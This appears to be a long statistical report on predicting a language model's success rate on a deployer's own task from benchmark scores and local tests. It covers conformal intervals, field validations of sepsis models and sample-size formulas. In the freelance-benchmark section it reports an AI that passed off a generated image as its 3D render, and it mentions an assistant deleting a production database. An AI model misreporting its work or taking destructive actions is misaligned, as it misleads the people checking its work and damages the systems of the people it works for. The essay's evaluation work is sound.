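If α is 10%, this is 5.5% with 20 policies and 9.91% with 1,000. With fewer than nine policies it is negative, so no cut-off can meet it. The insurer has to know that the marked policies are exchangeable with future ones and that the loss never rises as the system flags more. F1 breaks the second condition because it falls when the system flags irrelevant passages. Angelopoulos and Bates describe Learn then Test, a more general technique for such measures.

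These methods make individual outputs safer to use, but they do not estimate p. Two models with success rates of 70% and 95% can both have answer sets with 90% coverage, though the weaker model's sets will usually be larger.

### Calibrating on tasks

The insurer has to calibrate on past tasks to get an interval for the success rate on a new task. Scores on its eight earlier extraction tasks differed from the headline score of 85% by 1, 3, 9, 11, 11, 13, 15 and 17 points. The headline score was fixed in advance, so the insurer can use all eight tasks for calibration without setting any aside to build a prediction rule.

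For 90% coverage, the rank is 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there are only eight errors. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) sets the error to infinity in this case, so the interval for a success rate is 0% to 100%.

The new task has a 1 in 9 chance of having the largest error of all, and without assumptions about the shape of the distribution, the earlier errors give no limit on how large it could be. With k past tasks that chance is 1 / (k + 1), so for a miss rate of α a finite interval requires

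k ≥ 1/α − 1.

This gives 9 tasks for 90% coverage and 19 for 95%. The insurer may prefer to set the lower and upper limits separately, since a model that averages 85% can fall much further below its average than above it. If each limit gets half the miss rate, the minimum is higher, as Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018) show in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*:

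| Coverage | Past tasks needed, same error on both sides | Past tasks needed, separate limits |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 9 |
| 90% | 9 | 19 |
| 95% | 19 | 39 |

Testing more items on each past task does not reduce these numbers. If the insurer had run 5,000 policies on each of its eight tasks instead of 50, it would know the eight errors more precisely but would still have only eight.

The insurer could accept slightly lower coverage. The largest of the eight errors is 17 points, so an interval from 68% to 100% has coverage of 8/9, or 89%. Once the insurer adds the result for exclusion clauses, which was 15 points below the headline score, it will have nine tasks and can give a 90% interval for its next extraction task, again 17 points either side of the headline score.

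This is almost the same width as a normal curve with a tau of 10 points would give, but the conformal width depends entirely on the largest error. If one earlier task had scored 50%, the interval would have extended 35 points either side. With so few tasks, a deployer avoids having to assume a normal curve but gets a much less stable width.

The insurer's eight past success rates are also estimates, each from 50 policies, so the recorded errors include sampling noise as well as real differences between tasks. Strictly, the interval is for the score that the next task would get on another 50 policies, not for its true success rate. Noise usually makes the interval too wide for the true rate. In the insurer's data, it makes the typical error about 10% larger. The result for exclusion clauses comes from only 20 policies, so it is noisier than the others and not quite exchangeable with them.

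### Average coverage and coverage for one kind of task

Intervals with 90% coverage over all tasks can be wrong every time for one kind of task. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population with 90% of people in group A and 10% in group B. If the intervals always contain the true value for group A and never for group B, they have exactly 90% coverage. In the same way, a developer could give valid 90% intervals for a family of extraction tasks even if every interval for complicated insurance documents was wrong.

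Ideally, the coverage would be 90% for each individual case, given everything known about it. Statisticians call this conditional coverage, whereas conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage. Barber and colleagues restate a proof that no distribution-free method can guarantee conditional coverage with intervals narrow enough to be useful. When features vary continuously, such as a document's average sentence length, no past case exactly matches the new one. Unless we assume that similar cases have similar outcomes, the outcome could change abruptly at exactly the new case, so a method that guarantees coverage there must allow for almost any outcome. If outcomes have no upper or lower limit, its intervals have infinite average width. For a success rate, the same reasoning gives an average width of at least 90 percentage points.

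Barber and colleagues also studied the weaker goal of 90% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of cases. Simply using 99% intervals achieves this. They miss 1% of cases overall, so even if all the misses fall in one such group, they affect at most 10% of it. Barber and colleagues proved that no distribution-free method does substantially better. However, 99% intervals require at least 99 past tasks and would usually be very wide.

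If the deployer can name the groups that matter, it can calibrate the intervals for each group separately. The insurer could set the interval for a new task with a complicated document using only the errors from past tasks with complicated documents. It has to know which group a task belongs to before seeing the result, and it needs at least nine past tasks in each group for 90% coverage. The guarantee then holds for complicated documents as a group, but still not for every task in that group.

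Good average coverage and short intervals are not enough to show that a method is useful. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 60% of patients recover within four years and 80% within five. One doctor tells every patient "0 to 4 years". Another tells a random three quarters of patients "0 to 5 years" and the rest "0 years". Both are right for 60% of patients. The second doctor's intervals are shorter on average (3.75 years rather than 4), but a quarter of them are worthless. Min and colleagues recommend also checking how much the interval for the same case changes when the method is run again.

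### Items grouped into tasks

Pooling items from several tasks into one calibration set is a mistake when the next item comes from a new task. Items from the same task tend to resemble each other, so eight tasks with 50 policies each do not provide 400 exchangeable cases.

Dunn and colleagues proposed several ways around this. The simplest is to draw one item at random from each task, which leaves a set of exchangeable cases but discards most of the data. Another is to average the tasks' error distributions, giving each task equal weight. This uses all the data but reaches the target coverage only as the number of tasks grows. A third calibrates within each task and then across tasks, which keeps coverage at or above the target but makes the intervals very wide.

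Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, also give each task equal weight but reserve a share of 1 / (k + 1) for an infinite error, whatever the number of items per task. This restores the guarantee for any number of tasks. In their simulations, the target was 80%:

| Method | Coverage, 10 calibration groups of 2 | Coverage, 50 calibration groups of 5 |
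|---|---|---|
| Average of the groups' distributions | 77% | 80% |
| One random item per group | 82% | 80% |
| Within groups, then across groups | 89% | 96% |
| Lee and colleagues' method | 86% | 81% |

The deployer must know which task each item came from. Both the tasks and the items within each task must be exchangeable. Lee and colleagues' guarantee also requires that the number of items tested in a task does not depend on that task's place in the order.

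These methods predict the result for one new item from a new task, not the task's success rate. Such a prediction is useful when the result is graded, such as the F1 score for the next policy. If the result is either right or wrong and the model succeeds 85% of the time, a prediction set with 90% coverage generally has to include both outcomes, so the insurer learns nothing from it.

### Borrowing from related tasks

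A deployer that already has some local tests can get an interval with guaranteed coverage for its own task. *Optimal Conformal Prediction for Small Areas* (Bersson and Hoff, 2022) presents a method for this that avoids the poor coverage of shrinkage intervals for unusual areas.

The method tests each possible value for an area's next observation against that area's own sample and keeps the values that fit well enough. Data from other areas affect only how the method measures fit. Using these data makes the interval narrower if the area is typical. If the area is unusual, the interval may be wider than necessary, but its coverage stays at the target.

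The insurer could use this method to predict a range for the F1 score on its next policy, with a coverage guarantee specific to exclusion clauses. For 90% coverage, it would need at least nine marked policies and would have to know that they are exchangeable with the next one, but not whether its other tasks are similar. The range would still be for one policy's score, not for p.

A deployer with even fewer local tests can rely more on other tasks. In *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks*, Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2021) trained a model on many related tasks to predict the size of the errors on a new task from a few examples of it. They then corrected these predictions using a separate set of calibration tasks.

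In one experiment, the task was to predict how strongly molecules act in different chemical tests, with 16 examples from each new test. At 95% coverage, the standard method gave infinite intervals because it needs at least 19 examples. With the auxiliary tasks, the intervals averaged 3.44 units wide on a logarithmic scale and contained the true value 97% of the time. In another experiment, the task was to identify which of ten relations connects two things named in a sentence, with 16 examples of each relation. At 95% coverage, the standard method returned all ten relations, while the method using auxiliary tasks returned an average of 1.65 and reached the target coverage.

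The gain comes from weakening the guarantee, which holds on average over tasks instead of for each one. The tasks must be exchangeable, and an unusual task could have much lower coverage. The basic theory also assumes that the error distribution on every calibration task is known exactly. When researchers estimate it from samples, the guarantee holds only on average over those samples. Fisch and colleagues offer a stricter version that accounts for this uncertainty, but it widened the average interval from 3.44 to 5.25 in the chemistry experiment.

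### Shifted data

Suppose the insurer uses an interval method that someone else calibrated on a benchmark's policies. The method predicts a graded score for each policy, and its intervals contain the true score for 97% of standard policies, 85% of amended ones and 70% of bespoke ones. The benchmark's policies are 60% standard, 25% amended and 15% bespoke, so overall coverage is 90%. The insurer's policies are 20% standard, 30% amended and 50% bespoke, so overall coverage drops to 80%, even though coverage within each category is the same.

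Weighted conformal prediction corrects for this kind of covariate shift. It weights the calibration errors by the same ratios used to reweight a score by category, so an error on a bespoke policy gets a weight of 3.3 and an error on a standard one gets a weight of one third. It then finds the point below which 90% of the total weight lies, with the new case's weight included in the total.

Uneven weights make the calibration set less informative. With the insurer's mix, 100 benchmark policies provide about as much information as 48 equally weighted ones. The insurer also has to know the ratios and meet the same two conditions that apply to reweighting a score.

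When the shift is unknown, there is still a limit on the damage. If each calibration case comes from a distribution that differs from the new one by ε_i, coverage is at least

1 − α − 2 × (weighted sum of the ε_i).

Here ε_i is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If every ε_i is 5%, a nominal 90% interval still has at least about 80% coverage. In practice nobody knows these differences, but the formula supports giving more weight to recent cases.

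Angelopoulos and Bates tried this on temperature predictions, with data that switched to a new period partway through. Intervals based on all past errors contained the true temperature too rarely. Intervals based only on a recent window of errors reached the target coverage and recovered quickly after the switch. An insurer could likewise drop old results when it changes its policy wording or when its supplier updates the model.

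### Calibrating for extrapolation

When a deployer wants to predict how a new, stronger model will perform, weighting cannot correct for the shift, because no calibration case resembles the new one. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) addresses a similar problem. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, from its size and the amount of training. Developers fit the formula to small, cheap models and use it to predict the loss of large ones.

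Bryant and Liu warn against using the spread of repeated fits as the interval. That spread measures uncertainty about the fitted curve, but a new result can also lie off the curve because of noise or because the formula is wrong. They instead calibrate on errors from practice extrapolations:

1. Sort the past training runs along the direction of extrapolation, such as computing cost.
2. Fit the formula to the cheapest 40% and record its errors on the more expensive runs.
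3. Move the cut-off up by 5 percentage points and repeat, stopping once it passes 85%.
4. Pool the errors and set separate lower and upper limits, each with a miss rate of 5%.

They applied this to seven large language models that took 1.7 to 5.4 times as much computing as the models used for fitting. Their formula's predictions were close to the actual losses and had narrow intervals. Predictions from the older Chinchilla formula were too high and had wider intervals.

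Seven models are too few to check a claim of 90% coverage. If the true coverage were 80%, all seven results would still fall inside their intervals about 21% of the time. The rank argument also does not strictly apply, because the same runs supply errors at several cut-offs and the final extrapolation may go further than the practice extrapolations.

Even so, this is a better way to calibrate than holding out runs at random, and a deployer could do the same with benchmark scores by sorting models by release date, predicting each one from earlier models only, and using those errors to set the interval for the next release. BenchPress does not calibrate this way, so its intervals are most trustworthy for models and benchmarks like those already in its table. In the benchmark-compression experiments, ridge regression's average error was more than four times as large for stronger models as for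 similar ones, so a 90% interval calibrated on the similar models would probably have missed most of the stronger ones.

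## How scores have held up in real deployments

A conformal interval calibrated on past tasks has its stated coverage for a new task only if the tasks are exchangeable, and benchmark data alone cannot confirm that they are. The direct check is to run the model where people will use it and compare the results with the published score. Medicine has the best record of such comparisons because hospitals have made them for years with prediction software from outside companies.

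### Sepsis warnings in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. The electronic medical records software that Epic Systems supplies to many US hospitals includes a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated the first version on 405,000 patient encounters and reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for ranking patients who developed sepsis above those who did not.

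The best-known outside test is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). It covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, it flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

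Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which the researcher considers too imprecise to be useful to doctors. This difference in definition is an example of concept shift. Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it reduces false alarms. With a higher threshold, the tool would also miss more cases, and its AUC would stay the same.

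Another problem was that the model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model could not distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment. An insurer could have a similar problem if the contracts in a benchmark had a heading above every exclusion and the insurer's own policies did not.

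Results at other hospitals varied even more. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of the first version found AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, which matched the advertised accuracy.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first. For each system, they found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

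| Health system | AUC | Threshold | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis rate | Cases that began in the emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 4.1% | 39% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 6.4% | 44% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 3.5% | 72% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 1.8% | 60% |

Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. The average in the outside test was 0.87, so Epic's figures were a fair guide to the typical hospital, but they understated the variation. The outside results covered a range of 10 points, compared with 3 in Epic's. Sampling error in each AUC was only about half a point, so nearly all of the variation in the outside results reflects real differences between health systems.

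Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis present on arrival than sepsis that develops in hospital. The two systems with the lowest AUCs contributed data only from large referral hospitals, which treat more complex patients. An insurer that sells complicated policies is in a similar position to these hospitals.

Hospitals could not tell from even a good AUC how the alerts would perform. MetroHealth's threshold of 35 would catch fewer than 60% of sepsis cases at Michigan, where the matching threshold was 14. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common among MetroHealth's patients.

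These figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, since Epic advises against scoring them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If we count them as missed, the model caught 42% of cases there instead of 60%. The figures may also be biased in the model's favour, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study used those orders to define sepsis.

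*Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis treatment, reports that a model called Sepsis Watch performed well across several health systems but calls such results uncommon. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, a review of 235 models that predict deaths from sepsis, found an average AUC of 0.79 in external tests. The review attributes 96% of the variation between studies to real differences rather than sampling error, though the studies covered different models as well as different hospitals.

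### Repeated local validation and its cost

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue that a good result at one hospital cannot guarantee a good result at another, and that patients and medical practice change over time. They conclude that each hospital should test a model before using it and keep testing it afterwards. Wong and colleagues likewise advise hospitals to check Epic's new version on their own patients. Outside medicine, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a draft method that any organisation can use to design tests around its own goals.

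The main objection to requiring local testing is the number of patients and the time it takes. MetroHealth would need to follow about 5,600 patients to observe 100 sepsis cases, and even then the estimated share of cases caught would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Small hospitals could wait years for enough cases. Nong and colleagues' *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025) found that only 61% of hospitals with predictive models had checked their accuracy on local data. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to have done so, which suggests that a strict requirement would be hardest on poorer hospitals.

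The insurer needs fewer policies for a test than the sepsis study needed patients, because every policy provides a result and only a few percent of patients develop sepsis. But the insurer's staff have to read each policy, while the sepsis study identified cases automatically from medical records.

Small local tests can also mislead. If 50 hospitals each tested the same model on 20 sepsis cases, their results would vary widely even if the model worked equally well everywhere. Psychologists who study hiring have argued about this problem for half a century.

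### Validity generalization in hiring

Employers use tests of reasoning, knowledge or personality to choose staff. A test's validity is the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance. For much of the twentieth century, studies of the same test for similar jobs gave very different validities at different companies. Most psychologists concluded that validity depended on details of the workplace and that every employer therefore needed its own study.

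Frank Schmidt and John Hunter challenged this in *Development of a General Solution to the Problem of Validity Generalization* (1977). They argued that much of the apparent variation came from small samples and other flaws in the studies. A typical study had about 70 employees. Even if the true validity were 0.25 everywhere, studies of that size would give results from about 0.03 to 0.47, so some employers would conclude that the test worked well and others that it was useless.

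Their method subtracts the variation that these flaws would produce from the variation observed, much like the calculation of tau. If little variation remains, an employer can rely on the average of all the studies, which will usually be more accurate than a local study of 70 people and costs nothing extra.

Defenders of local studies reply that with few studies this subtraction is imprecise, as it is for tau. The average also depends on statistical corrections. Schmidt and Hunter's approach adjusts for the fact that employers see the performance only of people they hired, whose scores vary less than those of all applicants. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that researchers had often over-corrected for this. They estimated the validity of general cognitive ability tests at 0.31, compared with the widely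 used figure of 0.51. Employers who relied on 0.51 would all have made the same error, and more studies with the same corrections would not have revealed it.

Newman, Jacobs and Bartram (2007), in *Choosing the Best Method for Local Validity Estimation*, proposed combining the general average with the local study by Bayesian weighting, on the same principle as shrinkage. They compared this with using either source alone. The best choice depends on how much validity truly varies between workplaces and how much data each source has. Choosing a method is therefore a question of measurement rather than principle, which is the most useful lesson the insurer can take from hiring.

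But validity, like AUC, measures how well scores rank people, and the insurer needs a success rate. The sepsis model's AUCs varied only moderately between hospitals, while its thresholds varied almost threefold. So evidence that rankings generalize is only weak support for applying a headline score to new work.

### Accuracy and reliability in AI agents

Evidence on language models is much more recent. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises a study of 14 models with over 500 benchmark runs and 12 measures of reliability. The final paper on the study, by Rabanser and colleagues, covers 15 models. The researchers worked in a laboratory, but they varied conditions that also vary in real use. Besides repeating each task, they reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail 20% of the time.

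Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, an average of scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. Reliability improved moderately on a customer-service benchmark and hardly at all on GAIA, whose 165 tasks are more open-ended. Newer models' stated confidence matched their accuracy better on average, but it was not consistently better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

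A model's accuracy can rise while its consistency falls. Suppose a model always succeeds or always fails on each of 100 tasks. A new version succeeds half the time on 10 tasks that the old one always failed, and performs the same on the rest. Its accuracy is 5 percentage points higher, but its consistency score, the average of (2p_i − 1)² where p_i is the success rate on task i, drops from 1 to 0.9.

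High accuracy guarantees high consistency only when the success rate is close to 100%. If p_i is the success rate on task i, consistency on that task is (2p_i − 1)², which equals 1 − 4p_i(1 − p_i). Average consistency must therefore be at least 1 − 4S(1 − S), where S is the average success rate. When S is 85%, average consistency can be anywhere from 0.49 to 1. When S is 99%, it must be at least 0.96.

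The agents handled broken tools well but were more sensitive to reworded instructions. Rabanser and colleagues measure the effect of rewording by dividing accuracy on the reworded instructions by accuracy on the originals. If that ratio were 0.9 for the insurer's model, a success rate of 85% with the standard prompt would fall to about 77% once staff used their own words.

The study used only one agent setup per benchmark, and the customer-service benchmark had just 26 assignments after the researchers excluded 24 with errors. Exact comparisons between models are therefore uncertain, but the general finding that accuracy and consistency can diverge is more secure.

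### Paid freelance projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* is closer to real work. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as architectural plans, animations, product designs and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

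When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed 41.3% for that model, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the standard error of the top score is about 3 percentage points.

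Part of the increase came from better tools and larger budgets. Models in the first tests had $30 per project, while Fable 5 had $150, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised its drafts. The same model will probably do worse at a company that gives it fewer tools or a smaller budget.

Other scores would not have predicted these results well. In Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2 scored 4.6 points higher than Fable 5.1 on AA-Briefcase, another benchmark of office work, but 23.4 points higher on the Remote Labor Index. GPT-6 Astra was 9.5 points behind Fable 5.1 on AA-Briefcase but about 3 points ahead on the index, though that lead is small enough to be chance.

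The index is an average over very different kinds of work. At launch, the few successes were mainly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. With an overall rate of 41.3%, the rate for a type of work that makes up 10% of the projects could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The length of a project does not help narrow that range. The Center for AI Safety found that success was no lower on projects that take humans longer, because some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, were still beyond the models.

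The Center also tested whether an AI judge could replace the human ones. It tuned the judge to match human decisions on older models, then applied it to two new ones. The AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while the human judges passed 6.25% and 8.33%. It still ranked the models well. In one case, GPT-5.5 had made an attractive picture with an image generator instead of rendering its own poor 3D model, and a judge could catch this only by opening the 3D file. An insurer that uses a model to grade extractions should therefore have staff recheck some of the grades whenever it changes the extraction model.

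### Tests on an organisation's own work

Few organisations publish how models perform on their own work alongside public scores. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its own index of general capability. The best public scores therefore did not guarantee acceptable work at this one organisation. The scores may still have been useful, because a model can be well below an employee's standard and yet be the best available.

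Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, similarly expect progress on the Remote Labor Index and two other benchmarks of professional work to go along with real usefulness. But the benchmarks' tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that a model could do a whole job.

### Why benchmark and field results differ

Benchmark makers tend to choose tasks that are easy to collect and quick to grade. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 argues that these tasks often cover only a narrow part of the ability the benchmark's name suggests. They can miss some kinds of failure entirely. On the Remote Labor Index, about 36% of the failed projects were incomplete and 18% had technical problems such as corrupt or empty files, neither of which can occur on a multiple-choice test.

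This selection can also make scores too low. Some benchmark makers remove every item that an existing model solves. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of getting each item right, and the makers keep only the items it got wrong. Its published score is 0%, but it would get about 70% of those items right on a second attempt. Wrong answer keys also lower scores. Accuracy on the customer-service benchmark rose clearly when Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty assignments.

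Models can also find shortcuts, ways to score well without the intended ability. According to shash42, a model can answer at least half the questions in MMMU Pro, a benchmark about images, without seeing the images. Leaked items, which a model has already seen in training, have a similar effect. If 10% of a benchmark's items had leaked and the insurer's model got them all right, an overall score of 85% would mean it scored 83% on the rest. If 40% had leaked, it would have scored 75% on the rest. So only a large leak could explain a 15-point gap by itself. The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its projects private to limit the risk of leaks.

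The people who use a model can matter more than any of these. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave language models written medical cases, and the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of them. Members of the public who worked through the same cases with the models' help named one less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people without that help. Some users left out important details, and others did not follow correct suggestions. This matters more for the insurer if claims staff ask the model questions in a chat window than if its system sends every policy to the model with a fixed prompt.

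The insurer can separate some of these causes with two checks:

1. Run a few hundred public benchmark items through its own prompt and tools. If the model scores well below 85%, the setup explains part of the gap.
2. Mark its local outputs again by the benchmark's rules. If many failures become successes, the two standards differ.

If neither check explains the gap, the likely causes are harder policies, leaked items or chance. The first check has a standard error of about 2.5 points with 200 items. It takes little staff time because the answers already exist.

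### Limits of the field evidence

Failures probably attract more attention than successes. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant that deleted a company's production database and a New York City chatbot that gave illegal business advice. Such cases show that serious failures happen, but not how often, because nobody counts the uses that went well.

The same bias can affect formal studies. Suppose 100 companies test a model, and 80 of them get a result that matches the public score. If 5% of the matches and 25% of the mismatches are published, readers will see four matches and five mismatches. More than half the published studies would report a gap, although only a fifth of the companies had one. Suppliers' case studies probably have the opposite bias.

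Field studies also take time. Wong and colleagues published their results almost a year after the last patient in their study. Over about the same length of time, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3%. A field study of a language model that took as long to publish would therefore probably describe a model that few companies still used.

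## How many local tests a deployer needs

Field studies of language models are scarce and quickly go out of date, so most deployers have to test a model on their own work. The number of tests they need depends on the decision, and other evidence can replace some of the tests.

### An interval for a small test

The usual formula, 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate, gives the insurer's 14 out of 20 a 95% interval from 50% to 90%. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many results follow a roughly normal curve. It also treats the observed rate as the true one when calculating the standard error. Both approximations are poor for small samples. With 19 right out of 20, the interval runs from 85% to 105%. With 20 out of 20, it shrinks to exactly 100%. A model with a true success rate of 95% gets all 20 right 36% of the time, so the interval would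 miss its true rate at least that often.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show both faults in real results from a 20-question test of tool use. They also simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known success rates. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

They recommend the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, or a simple Bayesian interval. Wilson's method considers each possible true rate, calculates the standard error that this rate would produce, and keeps the rate if the observed result is within 1.96 of those standard errors. If r is the observed rate, n the number of tests and z = 1.96, the limits are

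[ r + z²/(2n) ± z √( r(1 − r)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

For 14 out of 20, the interval runs from 48.1% to 85.5%. It extends further below 70% than above because a true rate near 50% produces more random variation than one near 85%. For 20 out of 20, the interval runs from 84% to 100%.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) compared many methods on samples of 15 to 100 items and also recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong results. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the test's own results, because they were almost always too narrow at these sizes.

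The insurer's interval barely includes the headline score of 85%. It also includes success rates far below the required 75%, so the first 20 tests do not show whether the model meets the requirement.

### Tests for a given precision

To estimate a success rate p to within h either side with 95% confidence, a deployer needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / h².

If the true success rate is 85%, estimating it to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 1.96² × 0.1275 / 0.0025, or 196 tests. A margin of 10 points takes 49 tests, and a margin of 2.5 points takes 784. If the true rate were 70%, a margin of 5 points would take 323 tests, because results vary more when the rate is closer to 50%.

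These figures assume a very large supply of future policies. If the insurer only needs the success rate on a fixed backlog of 1,000 policies, 164 tests are enough, because the tested policies are a sizeable part of the backlog. The figures also assume independent tests. Bowyer and colleagues found that in small samples of grouped questions, even the standard correction for grouping gave intervals with poor coverage. The insurer would do better to avoid the problem by testing only one or two policies with each standard wording.

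Often a deployer doesn't need a precise estimate, only enough evidence that the model meets a requirement R. To keep the chance of approving a model whose true rate is only R to 5%, and to have an 80% chance of approving one whose true rate is p, the number of tests is about

n = [ 1.645 √(R(1 − R)) + 0.84 √(p(1 − p)) ]² / (p − R)².

If the requirement is 75% and the model's true rate is 85%, the deployer needs 103 tests. If the true rate is 80%, the deployer needs 440. The further the true rate is above the requirement, the fewer tests the deployer needs.

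### The headline score, counted in tests

The headline score can replace some local tests. The average of n tests has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. As a guess for a new task from the same family, the headline score has a variance of about tau². It is therefore as informative as the number of local tests with the same variance:

worth of the headline score = p(1 − p) / tau².

Shrinkage weights the two kinds of evidence in this proportion, so the insurer can subtract the headline score's worth from the number of tests it needs:

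| tau | Worth of an 85% headline score | Tests still needed for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 3 tests | 193 |
| 10 points | 13 tests | 183 |
| 5 points | 51 tests | 145 |
| 3 points | 142 tests | 54 |

If tau were about 2.5 points, the headline score alone would give a margin of 5 points. For a tau of 10 points, the formula gives 12.75 tests, one more than the 11.75 imaginary tests in the beta-binomial model that Longjohn and colleagues use.

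The 95% interval for the insurer's own tau ran from about 6 to 21 points, so the headline score could substitute for 3 to 35 tests. Since even 35 is a small part of 196, the insurer should plan on doing most of the testing itself.

The formula holds only if the task belongs to the family used to estimate tau. Suppose the insurer takes a tau of 3 points from a set of simple extraction tasks and runs only 54 tests, but the model's true success rate on the insurer's complicated policies is 70%. If the model scores exactly 70%, the combined estimate will be about 81%, with an interval from roughly 75% to 86%. The true rate is well outside that interval, and the insurer would approve a model that falls short of its requirement.

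The 15-point gap between the local result and the headline score would be a warning, because the typical gap here should be about 6 points. An insurer that sees such a gap should disregard the headline score and run the full 196 tests.

### Very high reliability

Some uses require a success rate of 99% or more, for example if nobody checks the output before a customer relies on it. The simplest evidence is a long series of tests without a failure. If the true success rate were R, the chance of n successes in a row would be Rⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate exceeds R, that chance must be at most 5%:

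n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(R).

To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds at a task at least 95% of the time, a deployer needs 59 tests with no failures. Showing 99% reliability takes 299 tests, and 99.9% takes 2,995. As a rule of thumb, the number of tests is 3 divided by the failure rate the deployer will tolerate.

A good model can easily fail such a set of tests. A model with a true success rate of 99% has only a 55% chance of passing all 59 tests, and a model needs a true rate of about 99.93% to have an 80% chance of passing all 299. The deployer can instead decide in advance to allow one failure, which raises the required numbers of tests to 93, 473 and about 4,740. Deciding to allow it only after a failure has occurred would weaken the guarantee.

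Past scores are rarely precise enough to replace these tests. The insurer ran 50 policies on each of its earlier tasks. A model with a true success rate of 99% would get all 50 right 61% of the time, and one with a true rate of 97% would do so 22% of the time. A perfect score on an earlier task is therefore only weak evidence that the failure rate is 1% rather than 3%. Errors in a benchmark's answer key also limit precision. If 1% of the items are mislabelled, the benchmark cannot confirm a success rate of 99.9%.

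Without assumptions about how success rates vary across tasks, a deployer also needs at least 19 past tasks to set a lower limit with 95% coverage on a new task's success rate. If each past task needed 299 tests without a failure to show that its success rate exceeded 99%, the total would be 5,681 tests, far more than testing the new task directly would require.

Past evidence helps more if a deployer knows the model's success rate on the tasks it does badly. Suppose the model succeeds 99.9% of the time on 95% of tasks and 95% of the time on the other 5%, the bad tasks. After 33 tests without a failure, the chance that the new task is a bad one drops from 5% to below 1%. If the success rate on bad tasks is 98.5% instead, the same assurance takes 117 tests. Few deployers have enough data on rare bad tasks to tell which rate applies.

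### Adding cheap grades

Prediction-powered inference can reduce the number of policies that staff have to mark. It averages many proxy scores and corrects that average with a few true grades. If the proxy usually agrees with the true grade, the difference between them varies much less than the grades do, so staff can estimate the average difference from fewer marked policies.

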